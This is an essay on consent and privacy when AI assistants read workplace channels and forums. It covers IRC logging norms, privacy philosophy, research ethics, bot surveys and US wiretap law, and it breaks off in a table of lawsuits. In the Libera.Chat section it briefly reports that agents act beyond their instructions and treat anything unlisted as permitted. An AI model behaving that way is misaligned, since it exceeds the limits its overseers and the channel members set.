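The logger's norm comes from older chat networks such as freenode, which ran on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a system of text channels much used by programmers. On IRC, a person who joins a channel normally doesn't see what people wrote there earlier. freenode warned people considering publishing logs that most users, even in public channels, "don't weigh their comments with the idea that they'll be enshrined in perpetuity". Anyone who published logs regularly was expected to get permission from the channel's owners, announce it in the channel topic and give people a way to comment without being logged. Removing the names wasn't an easy alternative, because replies and context often reveal who people are.

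Libera.Chat, which former freenode staff founded in 2021, has a very similar rule. Its *Network policies* require that channel owners authorise public logging and that users be notified. They also advise operators to consider offering a way to make unlogged comments and a process for removing parts of the log. Publishing a single conversation requires permission from everyone in it, presumably because a few people can all be asked and have more reason to think their conversation is private.

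The norm rests on assumptions that hold for a log but may not for an AI. A log contains only what people wrote, so a member who reads it knows everything it reveals. It is also public, so Ines could look up her own entry as easily as her manager could. And a log matters mostly because it is published. The logging rule doesn't cover a member who keeps a private copy, which IRC programs have long made easy.

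Libera.Chat first tried to fit AI into this norm. *Establishing an etiquette for LLM use on Libera.Chat* allowed LLMs to take input from channels, asked that people be told as soon as possible if an LLM was seeing their activity, and applied the logging policy's permission requirement to training on channel logs. Most of this was etiquette rather than policy.

In May 2026 the network replaced it with a much stricter rule. *Monthly General Meeting, May 2026* (moonmoon, 2026) records a unanimous vote for an amendment that counts *any* LLM processing of a channel's content as public logging. Channels are opted out by default, and the active operators must agree before anyone collects the data. Telling people that an LLM is already there doesn't count as permission. Processing on one's own computer isn't exempt either, because nobody else can verify that the data stay there.

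Some of the other obligations address the problem of a reader nobody can question. The person who runs an LLM bot, or a human delegate, must be present in every channel the bot joins. Anyone who uses an LLM feature in their own chat program, such as translation, must tell each channel or private correspondent beforehand and be able to switch the feature off for particular people. The network also assumes that a bot may take any action its software permits, regardless of its instructions. This is a sound assumption for installers too, because instructions are the easiest part of a system to get around.

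Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) reports that people were still deploying agents built with OpenClaw and Hermes, two programs for running AI agents, without complying with the policy. Some had written emails suggesting they thought it didn't apply to their software. Staff decided against naming such programs in the policy because they believed that agents and their operators tend to treat anything missing from a list of examples as allowed. The meeting postponed changes to the policy until January 2027.

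Libera.Chat serves free-software communities, where many people dislike LLMs, so its vote is poor evidence of what a sales team would want. The amendment is also rather crude, because it puts a member who has one message translated in the same class as a company that stores the whole channel. That makes sense on a network where strangers run software that nobody can inspect. A company that has a contract with its vendor and can read the documentation can more easily treat different uses differently. The network's experience is still useful to such a company, because people with a settled rule for loggers tried it on AI systems and decided that an announcement wasn't enough.

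### Whether it counts if only a machine reads

The most direct counterargument is that no person reads the messages. Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, made this argument in a 2005 newspaper article about intelligence agencies. He argued that the machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy", and that the first sifting by computer even protects privacy because it keeps people from reading most private data. The privacy law blog TeachPrivacy quotes and criticises his argument.

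Google relied on much the same idea when it launched Gmail in 2004. Its software scanned the text of emails to choose which advertisements users saw, and the company told critics that no human read anybody's mail. Some of the lawsuits that followed came from people who had no Gmail account but had written to somebody who did, so they were non-users in the same way as Ines. In 2017 Google announced that it would stop using the text of emails to personalise advertisements.

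Legal scholars disagree about automated scanning of messages. Boyden (2012), in *Can a Computer Intercept Your Email?*, argued that under US wiretapping law a message is intercepted only if a human could become aware of its contents. Boyden thought other areas of law should deal with any harm from automated processing. Bankston and Stepanovich, in *When Robot Eyes Are Watching You*, concluded that a robot reading your email is as bad as a human reading it, and possibly worse.

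Matthew Tokson, another legal scholar, agreed with Posner that people lose no privacy when only automated systems see their information, but he wanted to protect internet users. American courts have held that people give up their constitutional protection against searches for information they voluntarily disclose to a third party. If an email provider's computers count as a third party, nearly everything people do online loses that protection. Tokson argued that giving information to a machine isn't disclosure. So the claim that machines don't intrude can also protect the people whose messages they process, at least against the police.

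The philosopher Kevin Macnish's *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2016) offers a theory that supports Posner's remark. It compares two accounts of privacy. On the control account, people lose privacy when they lose control over their information. On the access account, they lose it only when somebody gets at the information. Macnish imagines leaving a diary in a café and coming back half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. The stranger has not opened it and hands it back. The owner lost control of the diary for half an hour, but it is hard to see what privacy the owner lost. By the same reasoning, a government that collects emails and never looks at them hasn't violated anybody's privacy. Macnish later added that access requires somebody who can understand the information, so an automated system without understanding can't diminish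 privacy by itself.

The diary example is a persuasive argument against treating every loss of control as a loss of privacy. But Macnish doesn't conclude that collection is harmless. In another version, the stranger hasn't opened the diary but guesses from the owner's face that it contains something embarrassing, and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. The owner's privacy is intact, but the owner is much worse off than if the stranger had read a few pages and forgotten them. People who don't know whether anyone has looked will act as if someone has, and Macnish thinks this can make them more cautious about what they say and do. Something similar could happen on a small scale in the sales channel, where Ines may stop giving reasons when she asks for help.

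Macnish also explains why losing control is risky, using a scheme from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff that distinguishes who makes a decision, who benefits from it and who is harmed if it goes badly. While the diary is in my pocket, I fill all three roles. Once a stranger has it, the stranger decides and may benefit, and I bear the harm. An assistant's memory store puts Ines in a similar position. Her employer decides who may query it and gets most of the benefit, while she bears most of the risk that the appointment comes up at the wrong moment. This is perhaps the best reason for asking her consent, since asking gives part of the decision back to the person most at risk.

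In *Schrödinger's Robot* (2019), the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr argues that a machine can diminish a person's privacy even if no human observes them. He starts from the idea that how private people are depends on what others know about them. On his account, a machine doesn't need consciousness to know something in the relevant sense. It only needs to form beliefs by a reliable process, and it can then act on those beliefs in ways that affect a person's opportunities without any human being aware of it. Kerr describes his claim as modest, and he leaves open when it is wrong for machines to diminish privacy.

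Kerr's argument has become stronger since he wrote it, because today's assistants are much more capable than the systems he discussed. Mail scanners in 2004 could match words to advertisements, whereas Claude can connect Priya's theory with Devon's evidence. Someone could still deny that Claude understands anything, but then Macnish's added condition makes Ines's privacy depend on an unsettled question in the philosophy of mind, which the person installing the assistant can't be expected to answer.

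Smarter eavesdroppers, human or machine, also pick up more information about us, and subtler information, as the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, points out. Suppose that over four months Ines moves five Thursday calls, asks a colleague how long sick pay lasts, and declines a summer trip. None of the members has connected these remarks, because they came weeks apart in different threads. An assistant that has read them all can conclude that she is seriously ill, though it may be wrong. If the manager then learns from it that she is ill, which she never told anybody, she has clearly lost privacy on Macnish's access account.

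The machine-reading argument works only if nothing the machine learns reaches a person who didn't already have it. Gmail's advertisements came fairly close to meeting this condition, since account holders saw them beside mail they could already read. The plaintiffs' allegation that Google also built profiles of users was more serious. An assistant in a work channel is far from meeting the condition, because people install it to tell them things. Schneier, in *The Problem With Computer Surveillance*, calls the defence that algorithms do the watching "just plain wrong". That goes a little too far, because a filter that checks a message, classes it as irrelevant and keeps nothing affects the sender much less than a colleague who reads it. The installer can accept Posner's point for such a filter and still reject it for a memory store.

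### A colleague with a good memory

Defenders of ambient assistants have a better argument when they compare them with members. When Ines wrote to Tom in front of nine other colleagues, she gave all of them her news. Any of them may remember it, write it down or mention it to the manager, and nobody thinks they need her consent. Slack lets them search the channel for her name. A colleague may well tell Tom about the hospital if he comes back from holiday and asks what he missed. An assistant that gives the same answer seems to be doing what a helpful member does.

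This is often right. A member who has an AI summarize a long thread before replying is reading what the others wrote for that member to read. The case is stronger for somebody who needs an aid to take part, such as a blind colleague whose software reads messages aloud and describes the pictures. Requiring everyone's agreement first would let any one of them shut that colleague out. An assistant can also be more discreet than a person. It doesn't hold grudges or get drunk, and Ines can ask it what it has noted about her, which she can't easily ask ten colleagues.

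The AI is comparable to a member only as long as its reading helps a member do what members already do, the results stay with people who were in the conversation, and little is kept afterwards.

Scale is the most obvious change. Tom remembers the call he has to take and the appointment, but not the other four Thursdays. People can speak fairly freely in a channel of eleven because their colleagues forget most of what they write. The channel's history weakens this protection but doesn't remove it, since somebody still has to think of looking, choose the right search terms and read the results. An assistant that has read everything can answer a vague question about how Ines has been doing this year, even if nobody suspected anything beforehand.

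People who were never in the conversation can also use the assistant's memory of it. A manager who wants to know what Tom remembers has to ask Tom, who can wonder why the manager is asking, decide that it's none of the manager's business and tell Ines afterwards. This protects her at least as much as Tom's forgetting does. An assistant may also decline, but after Liv's slip over the family call, nobody should count on it. The manager then risks nothing by asking, and Ines may never find out.

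A person's notebook also stays with that person, whereas an assistant's notes may be stored by a vendor and appear in another channel. An installer can test how closely the assistant resembles a member by imagining a colleague who does exactly what it does. This colleague speaks only when there is something useful to add, reads every message in every thread, writes down who said what, keeps the notes after people delete their messages, and answers questions about them from anyone who has access. Most teams would want to discuss such a colleague before the first day, even if they wouldn't object to a new member who only read the channel.

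### Matching the consent to what the system does

An AI therefore needs the consent that its functions require, whatever its maker calls it. Reading messages alone requires little. For anything else it does with them, the AI has the same duties as a human reader who does the same thing.

| What the system does | Nearest human reader | What the consent has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Receives only messages addressed to it and keeps nothing | A member who answers a question | Whoever addresses it agrees by doing so; the others should know it is there |
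| Reads everything, keeps nothing and answers only in the group | A member with an aid | Everybody knows that it also reads what they write to each other |
| Keeps a record that stays in the group | A logger | The group agrees beforehand, and people can speak off the record and have entries removed |
| Takes what it has read to other groups, or to the vendor for training | A logger who publishes, or a researcher | People agree to that particular use and know where their words may go |
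| Builds up a picture of individuals and answers questions about them | A researcher | Each person agrees for themselves, knows what the system may conclude, and can withdraw |

A system that does several of these things needs the consent required for the most demanding one. A bot that is activated only when somebody mentions it, but saves the messages above the mention, therefore counts as a logger. The last row deserves the strictest treatment because the system produces information about people that they haven't seen and might dispute. It also does so without the review board that would weigh the risks to them in a study.

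The rule also lets the installer limit what the system does instead of asking for more consent. Suppose a sales team wants an assistant that keeps customer records up to date. If an administrator can limit its notes to customers and stop it from saving anything about colleagues, the team needs the kind of agreement that people give to a logger, plus a clear explanation of which customer records the news goes into. If the product can't separate the two, adding it to the channel means keeping a file on Ines, and the company has to ask her about that.

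## Judging how private the members take the conversation to be

Ines will mind a file on herself more if she thinks of the sales channel as a conversation with ten colleagues than if she thinks of it as a noticeboard. Whoever installs the assistant therefore needs to know how private the members take the conversation to be, as well as what the system does. Public forums are a harder case than work channels, which at least limit who can read them. Researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether people who write in public forums have any say in what happens to their words. If they do, the members of a closed channel have a stronger claim to that say.

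### Whether open means free to use

Some researchers hold that they may use anything the public can read. *Research Ethics and the Internet* points out that researchers have traditionally not needed consent for material from television, radio, books and open records, and an open forum seems similar. The linguist Susan Herring argued in 1996 that a researcher observing a group that meets in the public domain need not announce it or ask anyone's permission. Bakardjieva and Feenberg report her view in *Involving the Virtual Subject*, along with a remark from a 1997 symposium that some online spaces are public "by their brute empirical nature".

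This rule is easy to apply, because anyone can quickly check whether a page needs a password, and it treats people who post as adults who know how websites work. It also lets researchers study groups that don't want to be studied, such as people who spread hatred. Bruckman doesn't accept that last argument. She thinks researchers owe such people the same treatment as anyone else, although she sees few limits on what a researcher may do when acting as a journalist or an ordinary user.

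The opposing view goes back to Storm King. In *Researching Internet Communities*, King (1996) proposed judging a group by its accessibility, meaning how public or private its online space actually is, and by its perceived privacy, meaning how much privacy the members assume they have. These can differ, because people in an open support group may trust each other to keep what they read private, and so discuss things they would tell very few people. King worried that such people could be psychologically harmed when they appear in a researcher's results. Sugiura (2016), in *Researching Online Forums*, recounts one of King's cases, in which a member of an email support group kept getting messages from would-be researchers. The member refused to "open up" online to be "dissected", even though these researchers had announced themselves.

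It is harder to establish whether members consider a conversation private than whether it requires a password. Bakardjieva and Feenberg note that under a strict version of King's standard, a single member's refusal could stop the study of a whole group. Their own attempt to study a group suggests that the two camps had been arguing about the wrong issue.

Researchers wanted to study the ethics of an online community through the archive of its open mailing list, to avoid disturbing the group. After several days of discussion, the members agreed to a study but not to the use of the archive, because they thought people should know what their messages may be used for when they write them. One woman refused to let the researchers save, analyse or quote anything she posted. "Read all you'd like," she wrote. "I simply don't want to be quoted." She didn't mind them watching the list and then asking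 the members questions, and they could quote the answers anonymously.

Bakardjieva and Feenberg concluded that the problem was alienation rather than privacy. They use "alienation" to mean taking what a person has produced and using it for a purpose that the person never intended and can't control. They don't demand consent for every study, since alienation isn't always harmful and the requirement would make some useful research impossible. But they think researchers should normally ask, preferably before the members write the messages.

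One mailing list is little evidence for a theory. Still, the distinction fits AI readers better than the debate over what is public or private, because an assistant with a memory store reads in order to use what it has read. A forum's openness is a good reason to let an AI read the threads, but a much weaker reason to let it save them, combine them or answer questions about the people who wrote them.

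### Positions in between

Most of the guidance for researchers falls between Herring and King. In *Ethical issues in qualitative research on internet communities*, Eysenbach and Till (2001) say that a researcher must first decide whether the postings are private or public communications, and that this depends partly on how the members see them. *How Cancer Survivors Provide Support on Cancer-Related Internet Mailing Lists* reports two signs they suggested. If people have to register to join a list, most of them probably regard it as a private place. If it has more than a hundred subscribers, they probably regard it as less private. The cancer researchers approached only lists with more than 200 subscribers.

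*Using the Internet for Surveys and Health Research* (Eysenbach and Wyatt, 2002) ranks private email as the most private service of its time, followed by chat rooms, mailing lists, newsgroups and websites. It adds that a group's norms matter as well as its size. In one online self-help group, the moderator discouraged professionals from joining unless they were survivors of sexual abuse. A researcher who wants to study such a group has to ask the members or get a waiver from a review board, even if an outsider could easily join.

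Bassett and O'Riordan argued in 2002 that much online writing is publication, and that researchers should respect the author's choice to publish. As Sugiura explains, they would rather credit such writers by name, as a book's author is credited, than disguise them as research subjects. Charles Ess, who helped write the first guidelines for internet researchers, objected that naming people may expose them. On many forums, both points apply to the same person. Someone who wrote a much-loved guide to repairing bicycle brakes probably wants an assistant to pass it on with her name attached. When she asks on the same forum how other people cope with a divorce, she is not publishing in that sense. Because her intent differs between messages, nobody can settle it for the whole forum at once.

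Bruckman allows researchers to use official archives. She counts an archive as official if the group announces it in the welcome message to new members, posts its address regularly or lists it among the frequently asked questions. She wanted a way to tell when members can reasonably expect privacy, so someone must have told them that the record exists. The test works just as well for an AI system's memory store.

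Other scholars have placed forums on a scale, with labels such as "semi-public" in the middle. Mackenzie (2016), in *Identifying informational norms in Mumsnet Talk*, credits that label to Sveningsson Elm and agrees with critics who think a scale only changes the question from whether a place is public to how public it is. The criticism is fair, because a person installing an AI can't tell from the label "semi-public" which uses the members would mind.

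The 2002 guidelines of the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), a scholarly society, distinguished fairly secure places for private exchange, such as chatrooms, from public pages such as blogs. They treated people more as subjects in the private places and more as authors on the public pages. The 2012 version put more weight on judging each case in its context. Version 3.0, from 2019, is the latest listed on the association's *Ethics* page, and AoIR still treated it as current when announcing a roundtable for August 2026. It extends the earlier advice to big data, AI and the whole course of a research project. A person applying it to an AI reader would therefore have to consider collection, storage and later use, as well as whether the forum is open.

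Such questions arise even on Wikipedia, which is meant to be open. Zimmer, Vitak and colleagues (2026), in *AOIR ETHICS IN ACTION*, describe a white paper on Wikipedia research that covers the risk of identifying editors and what the community expects of researchers.

Researchers are often far less careful than the guidelines recommend. *Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data* collects earlier reviews of health studies. Among papers that used Twitter data before 2015, 32% mentioned ethical approval and 12% informed consent. Among papers that used Facebook data, 48% had obtained approval and 10% consent. Some studies may have had good grounds for not asking, and others may have asked without reporting it. Still, a vendor who proposes "the same consent as a researcher" may mean the consent researchers usually obtain, not the consent the guidelines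 recommend.

### Following one message

Many of these scholars now recommend contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that people have privacy when information about them flows in a way that suits the setting in which they shared it, rather than when they keep it secret or control it. Telling a nurse about a rash is normal, but the same information would be out of place in a staff meeting. Describing a flow requires naming five things: the sender, the subject, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes from sender to recipient, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

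Suppose a woman using the name Saltmarsh posts in the chat section of an open forum for parents, where threads disappear after three months. She writes that her husband has been drinking again since the shipyard let him go, that she has started hiding the car keys, and that she would like to hear from anyone who has come through this.

The *sender* is Saltmarsh. The main *subject* is her husband, who hasn't posted and probably doesn't know about the thread. The *recipients* are the other parents on the forum, especially those who have lived with a drinker. Strangers can open the page, but she isn't writing to them. The *type of information* is a man's drinking and the loss of his job. The *condition* is unwritten and has several parts. She shares the information under a pseudonym, in return for advice, with people who may need the same kindness next week, and she knows that the thread will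 soon be gone.

Now the forum's owner adds an assistant that reads every thread and remembers what it reads. The next morning it points Saltmarsh to an older discussion in which another woman described getting her husband into treatment. The assistant is a new recipient, so the owner should have told the members about it. But the assistant used what Saltmarsh wrote to help her, as she wanted, and few people in her position would object.

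In November, eight months later, a recruiter asks the same assistant what it knows about men who used to work at the shipyard. The sender, subject and type of information are the same as before. But the recipient now decides whether to hire the husband, the thread should have disappeared long ago, and nobody is offering Saltmarsh advice. If the assistant has also connected her post with another that mentions her street, her false name no longer protects either of them. The page was always open to everyone, so a rule based only on access would treat the November answer the same as the helpful one.

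Nissenbaum treats a flow of information that breaks a setting's norms as suspect, but thinks someone can justify it by showing that it serves the setting's purposes better than the old one. A forum might, for instance, let an AI look for signs of suicide at night, when no moderator is awake.

The theory also has weaknesses. Mackenzie objects that Nissenbaum relies on intuition to identify the norms, and that the theory fits a visit to the doctor better than an online forum, where several settings overlap. Saltmarsh's sister-in-law, for example, may read the same forum. Mackenzie also thinks Nissenbaum pays too little attention to differences between people. Nissenbaum cites an experiment in which the type of information and the recipient's role were much better predictors of people's comfort with sharing than individual differences were. Mackenzie's own research gives reason to doubt that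 those two factors are enough to judge whether a particular person has agreed.

### What people in groups expect

Mackenzie studied Mumsnet Talk, the discussion forum of a large British website for parents. Mumsnet describes the forum as public, and anyone can read it. She observed it for five months in 2014 and chose two threads for close analysis. At first she saw no need to ask for consent, but after months of reading she changed her mind. She wrote to every user she wanted to quote or analyse in detail, and left out everyone who refused or didn't reply.

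One long-standing user, BertieBotts, compared the forum to a conversation in a pub, which anyone may join. She knew the forum was open and didn't mind somebody standing there and listening, but a person "hiding in the corner and taking notes" felt to her like an eavesdropper. Other users protected themselves by changing their usernames often or altering details such as a child's sex. Mackenzie used chat threads that disappear from the site after 90 days, and she recognised that saving and reproducing them gave them a different audience for much longer.

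People who had written in the same thread reacted very differently to Mackenzie's request. Some thanked her and said they had assumed their words were open to all. Others refused emphatically and seemed offended, and she often couldn't tell why from their posts. She concludes that norms are patterns of expectation rather than rules, and that a researcher can only find out how a particular person feels by asking.

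BertieBotts made up her mind by reading Mackenzie's blog. She was uneasy that Mackenzie had joined only for research, but reassured that Mackenzie was a mother and wrote much like the other users. Someone who wants to check an AI assistant in the same way will find a privacy policy instead of a personal blog.

Mackenzie's study can't show how common any of these views are, because she heard only from people who answered her, on one forum with a fairly uniform, largely middle-class membership. Other researchers have judged the same forum differently. *Representations of ‘risky’ drinking during pregnancy on Mumsnet* (2024) used threads that anyone could read without a profile, and left out usernames and whole quotations. This protects the writers fairly well against discovery by outsiders, but it doesn't help somebody who objects to the use itself, like the woman on the mailing list.

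In 2018, Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes published an exploratory survey of Twitter users. Few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should not do so without consent. Respondents' answers also depended a good deal on who was doing the research and what it was about.

There are better numbers for bots in group chats. Chou, Wang and colleagues, who had also tested what platforms send to bots, asked group members what they thought bots receive. For *Bot Among Us* (2026), they surveyed 374 people online between 4 and 7 October 2024, all of whom used messaging services regularly and had seen or used chatbots there. Of these, 244 answered about WhatsApp, 83 about Discord and 40 about Telegram.

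Only 41.7% of participants correctly identified which messages a bot on their platform can access. One common mistake was thinking that a bot gets only the messages it needs for its job. Another, especially among Telegram users, was thinking that a bot loses access to a message once it is deleted. People who considered themselves well informed about bots' access were no more likely to be right about which messages a bot can access. An installer therefore can't rely on the confident members of a group to explain to the rest what the assistant can read.

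Chou and colleagues then told participants what bots can actually access and asked again whether such access raised their privacy concerns. The share who agreed rose from 64.3% to 73.2%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 27.1% to 37.5%.

These figures cover 291 people. They leave out the Discord users because the questionnaire wrongly stated that bots on Discord have access to all messages, when only bots that Discord has approved for it do. Chou and colleagues found that leaving out these users did not affect their main conclusions.

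The rise in concern is real but modest, and the survey had no comparison group. Some people may report more concern simply because a researcher has just listed the risks and asked again. Nearly two thirds were already concerned before the researcher listed any risks, and that figure is harder to explain that way.

When asked what they would allow if they could decide, 41.6% of respondents chose only the messages a bot needs for its work, 31.1% chose only messages that mention it, and 14.5% chose all messages. Their preferences also depended on the bot's job. After "relevant messages only", the most common choice was access when somebody tags the bot if it sends reminders, and access to everything if it helps moderators. People seem willing to let a bot read widely if they can see why it needs to.

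The 14.5% is not a reliable forecast of how a sales team would vote on an assistant like Claude Tag. The survey covered bots that moderate groups, answer questions or send reminders, and excluded people who confused them with systems like ChatGPT. A team might prefer a more useful assistant, or might object more to one that can draw conclusions about its members. The respondents also probably understood bots better than most groups would, because people who had never noticed a bot couldn't take part and nearly two thirds of those who gave their background had technical work experience.

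### When expectations are mistaken or worn down

Even if all these figures are accurate, they may be a poor guide to what anyone owes the members, because the members' expectations may be wrong. Frankel and Siang, in a 1999 report on internet research, suggested that people may be more open online because of a false or exaggerated expectation of privacy. If a man on a train discusses his debts on the phone, believing that nobody can hear him, the other passengers have no duty to avoid hearing him.

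But the man can see the passengers, and they gain nothing from his mistake. Members of a group chat can't see what a bot receives, and an installer who knows they have misunderstood can correct them with one message. An installer who says nothing and collects what they write is taking advantage of the mistake. Besides, many of these expectations are views about how people ought to behave, not predictions. BertieBotts had such a view about Mumsnet. She made no factual error about the site, so showing her a settings page would not refute her view.

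Some expectations of privacy carry no weight. A person who posts a notice about a lost dog on every open board in town can't reasonably complain when strangers read it, or when an assistant repeats it to someone who has found a dog.

Companies' practices can also lower people's expectations of privacy. One participant in *Bot Among Us* said that so many companies already used their data that they "became numb to that". Another said that anyone who wants to take part in public servers "can't opt out of chatbots". If consent depends on what people expect, companies that ignore privacy for long enough will eventually have no duty to ask, because nobody will expect privacy.

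Judging how private members consider a conversation requires separating what they predict from what they would accept. Someone who has given up expects bots to read everything but still doesn't want them to. In the same survey, 39% of participants noticed bots in their groups every day, yet few wanted bots to have full access. Resignation is also poor evidence of consent, because consent has to be voluntary and people who say they have no way out are saying they have no choice.

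People may keep using a bot even if they mind what it can access. After learning what bots can access, 42.3% of participants said they would go on using them. Some of them probably don't mind very much, and gave the bots' usefulness as their reason. But others had to choose between putting up with a bot and leaving the group, and people don't usually leave their friends over a bot. Instead they may say less. After the disclosure, 68.4% said they would avoid controversial subjects in a group with a chatbot in it. This is only a stated intention, and many would surely forget it within a week, but a group that values frank conversation should take it seriously.

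Members' expectations of privacy can add to what an installer owes them but shouldn't reduce it. If members take a conversation to be private, the installer owes them more than the system's functions alone would require. If they have stopped expecting privacy, a system that builds up a picture of each of them still needs their agreement.

### Signs to check

An installer can't run a survey in every channel, but six features of a conversation usually show how private the members take it to be.

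| Sign | Members probably take it as more private if | What an AI reader changes |
|---|---|---|
| Entry barrier | People need an invitation, approval or a password | The AI may answer questions from people who never got past the barrier |
| Size | Members know roughly who is there | It adds a reader that misses nothing, however small the group |
| Subject | People discuss health, family, money or each other | It can connect a passing remark with others that seemed harmless |
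| Permanence | Messages vanish or scroll out of sight, and nobody has announced an archive | Its memory may outlast the messages |
| Stated rules | The rules limit who may join or what may leave the group | It can break the rules without any member knowing |
| Real names | Members know each other, or use pseudonyms to keep what they write apart from their lives | It can link a pseudonym to a person, or a remark to a personnel record |

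Names are the hardest of these signs to interpret. On Mumsnet, pseudonyms let people speak privately in an open place, but pseudonyms might also suggest that members don't mind who reads, since nobody knows who is writing. Bruckman advises treating a pseudonym like a real name, because people can often trace it and because its owner cares about its reputation. Real names in a work channel may suggest less privacy, since everyone is writing on the record, but any harm from exposure falls directly on an identifiable person who could lose their job.

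The other signs can mislead too. A forum may call itself public, as Mumsnet does, and still have regular users who write for each other. A channel with 300 members may feel small because only six of them write, which the hundred-member mark that Eysenbach and Till suggested for mailing lists won't reveal. One service may also contain several levels of privacy. Perez Vallejos, Koene and colleagues (2017), in *Accessing Online Data for Youth Mental Health Research*, describe Kooth, a British counselling service for young people, whose users can expect more privacy in a one-to-one talk with a counsellor than in the peer forum. An installer who judges a whole workspace by its busiest public channel will misjudge how private the small channels are.

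Ines's channel is closed, has eleven members and uses real names, which suggests a private conversation. It also keeps its full history and deals mostly with customers, which suggests a working record. The members would probably not mind if the assistant told a colleague in another team about the buyer's departure, but Ines almost certainly considers the hospital appointment in the same message more private.

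When the signs conflict, the installer can ask a few members, preferably including someone who rarely writes, two things before adding the assistant: who they think reads their posts, and whether the last month's messages contain anything they wouldn't want repeated outside the channel. If the members name only colleagues as readers, they have been writing without an AI reader in mind, including in the message history the assistant would read on its first day.

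## Checking what the law requires

A judge deciding whether an assistant may read Ines's channel would look mainly at who took part in the conversation, how the assistant got the messages, and where the members were when they wrote them, and less at how private the channel feels. The result can differ a good deal from what the members would think fair, because legislators had other problems in mind. American lawmakers passed the wiretap laws to stop people from tapping telephones, so these laws mostly govern how messages are captured and hardly restrict a manager who asks about Ines in May. European data protection law covers information from collection to deletion, but it often lets an organisation use that information without anybody's consent.

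### Whose consent American law requires

The federal rule, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA), forbids intercepting a communication unless one party to it has agreed. The act extended an older wiretap law to email and other electronic messages. If Tom turns on a note-taker during a call with Ines, his agreement is enough, and he doesn't have to tell her.

Some states require everyone's consent. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* lists California, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington. Most others, including Texas and New York, require only one participant's consent. Federal law does too, but it doesn't override stricter state laws. If one person on a call is in Texas and another in California, the safe course is to ask everyone.

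Under federal law, one party's consent doesn't protect someone who intercepts a conversation to commit a crime or a tort (a wrong a person can sue over). People whom AI note-takers have recorded argue that taking their speech to train a model is a tort. In *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem*, published on 12 August 2026, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg expected this argument to struggle in California's federal courts, because the appeals court above them requires a wrongful purpose beyond the interception itself. The next day, a federal judge in San Jose found the argument plausible in the suit against the note-taker Otter, according to O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*.

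Another exception, for the ordinary course of business, helps vendors. A patient sued Heartland Dental because AI in its telephone service, supplied by RingCentral, analysed patients' calls. In January 2026 the court ruled that the exception applied because the analysis was a core part of the service. According to Inside Class Actions, the court called refining the AI with call data "at minimum incidental" to the service. The court dismissed the suit but left the patient free to try again, and National Law Review describes the case as continuing.

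Plaintiffs suing over AI systems that read conversations most often use California's 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act. Section 631 forbids reading a message in transit, or learning its contents, "without the consent of all parties". Section 632 forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. Section 632.7 covers calls on mobile and cordless phones, and Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026) point out in *The Wave Continues to Build* that it applies whether or not the call was confidential. A person can claim $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is more, so a company whose AI note-taker has thousands of users can face a very large claim even if each speaker was harmed only slightly.

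Under California's section 631, a system that stores nothing may still break the law, because learning the contents of a conversation is enough. Most groups would be less strict about such a system.

### Whether the provider is a tool or a listener

A party to a conversation cannot eavesdrop on it, so most of the California cases depend on whether the AI's provider counts as part of one of the parties or as a third party listening in.

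Two old telephone cases represent opposite ends of the dispute. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own call and later played the tape to others. The court found no violation of section 631, because the other speaker knew the man was listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), somebody secretly listened to a man's call with his ex-wife, at her request, and California's highest court found that this could violate the section. It considered repeating a conversation afterwards quite different from sending it live to an "unannounced second auditor, whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device". The court had therefore rejected the idea that a machine can't listen, two decades before Posner defended that idea in a newspaper.

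Judges disagree about whether an AI provider is its customer's tool, like a tape recorder, or a third party, like a person listening on a phone extension. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes the two tests they use in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (2025). Under the "extension" test, the provider is a tool as long as it only captures and hosts data for its customer. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a company that recorded visitors' clicks on a client's website passed this test because nobody alleged that it used the data for its own purposes. Under the "capability" test, the provider is a third party if it *can* use the communications for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

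Eliza Taylor ordered a pizza by telephone from a Domino's in Delano, California. An automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's, and she gave it her name, address and credit card number. She says she didn't know the voice belonged to ConverseNow, which sells AI assistants to restaurants and states on its website that millions of live conversations a month help its system improve. In August 2025, the judge adopted the capability test and refused to dismiss the case. Like most rulings on AI readers, this one came before any evidence was presented, so the judge assumed Taylor's allegations were true and decided only whether they would amount to a violation.

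The main argument for the capability test is that section 631 has a separate clause against using unlawfully learned information. That clause would be nearly redundant if a provider became a listener only by using the data. The test also helps people like Taylor, who can't look inside the provider's systems to prove what it does with a call. One objection is that almost any company that processes messages on its own servers could technically use them, so a judge who applied the test strictly would treat nearly every cloud service as an eavesdropper. In practice, judges have usually wanted some sign of use, such as a privacy policy that reserves the right to use data to improve products.

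*Yockey v. Salesforce* shows that how a company uses written messages can affect whether it counts as a third party. Customers had typed into website chat windows that ran on software from Salesforce, the owner of Slack. In 2023 the judge found that the complaint didn't allege enough to treat Salesforce as a third party. The plaintiffs then added details about how Salesforce allegedly used the chats to train its AI models, and in 2024 the judge let the claim proceed.

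So whether the vendor trains on the messages, which is one of the installer's seven questions, may also decide whether the vendor is legally a listener. A contract that forbids the vendor to use the messages for its own purposes is a strong argument that the vendor is only a tool. But it may not satisfy a judge who considers only whether the vendor is technically able to use them, and Holland & Knight (2026) notes that courts haven't set clear rules yet.

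### The cases against AI readers

Five lawsuits are most relevant to AI systems that listen to or read other people's conversations. The status given for each comes from the latest court reports and law firm publications, dated between August and late November 2026.

| Case | Speech or writing | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*, federal court, California | Speech in online meetings | On 13 August 2026 the judge let the main wiretap claims go forward |
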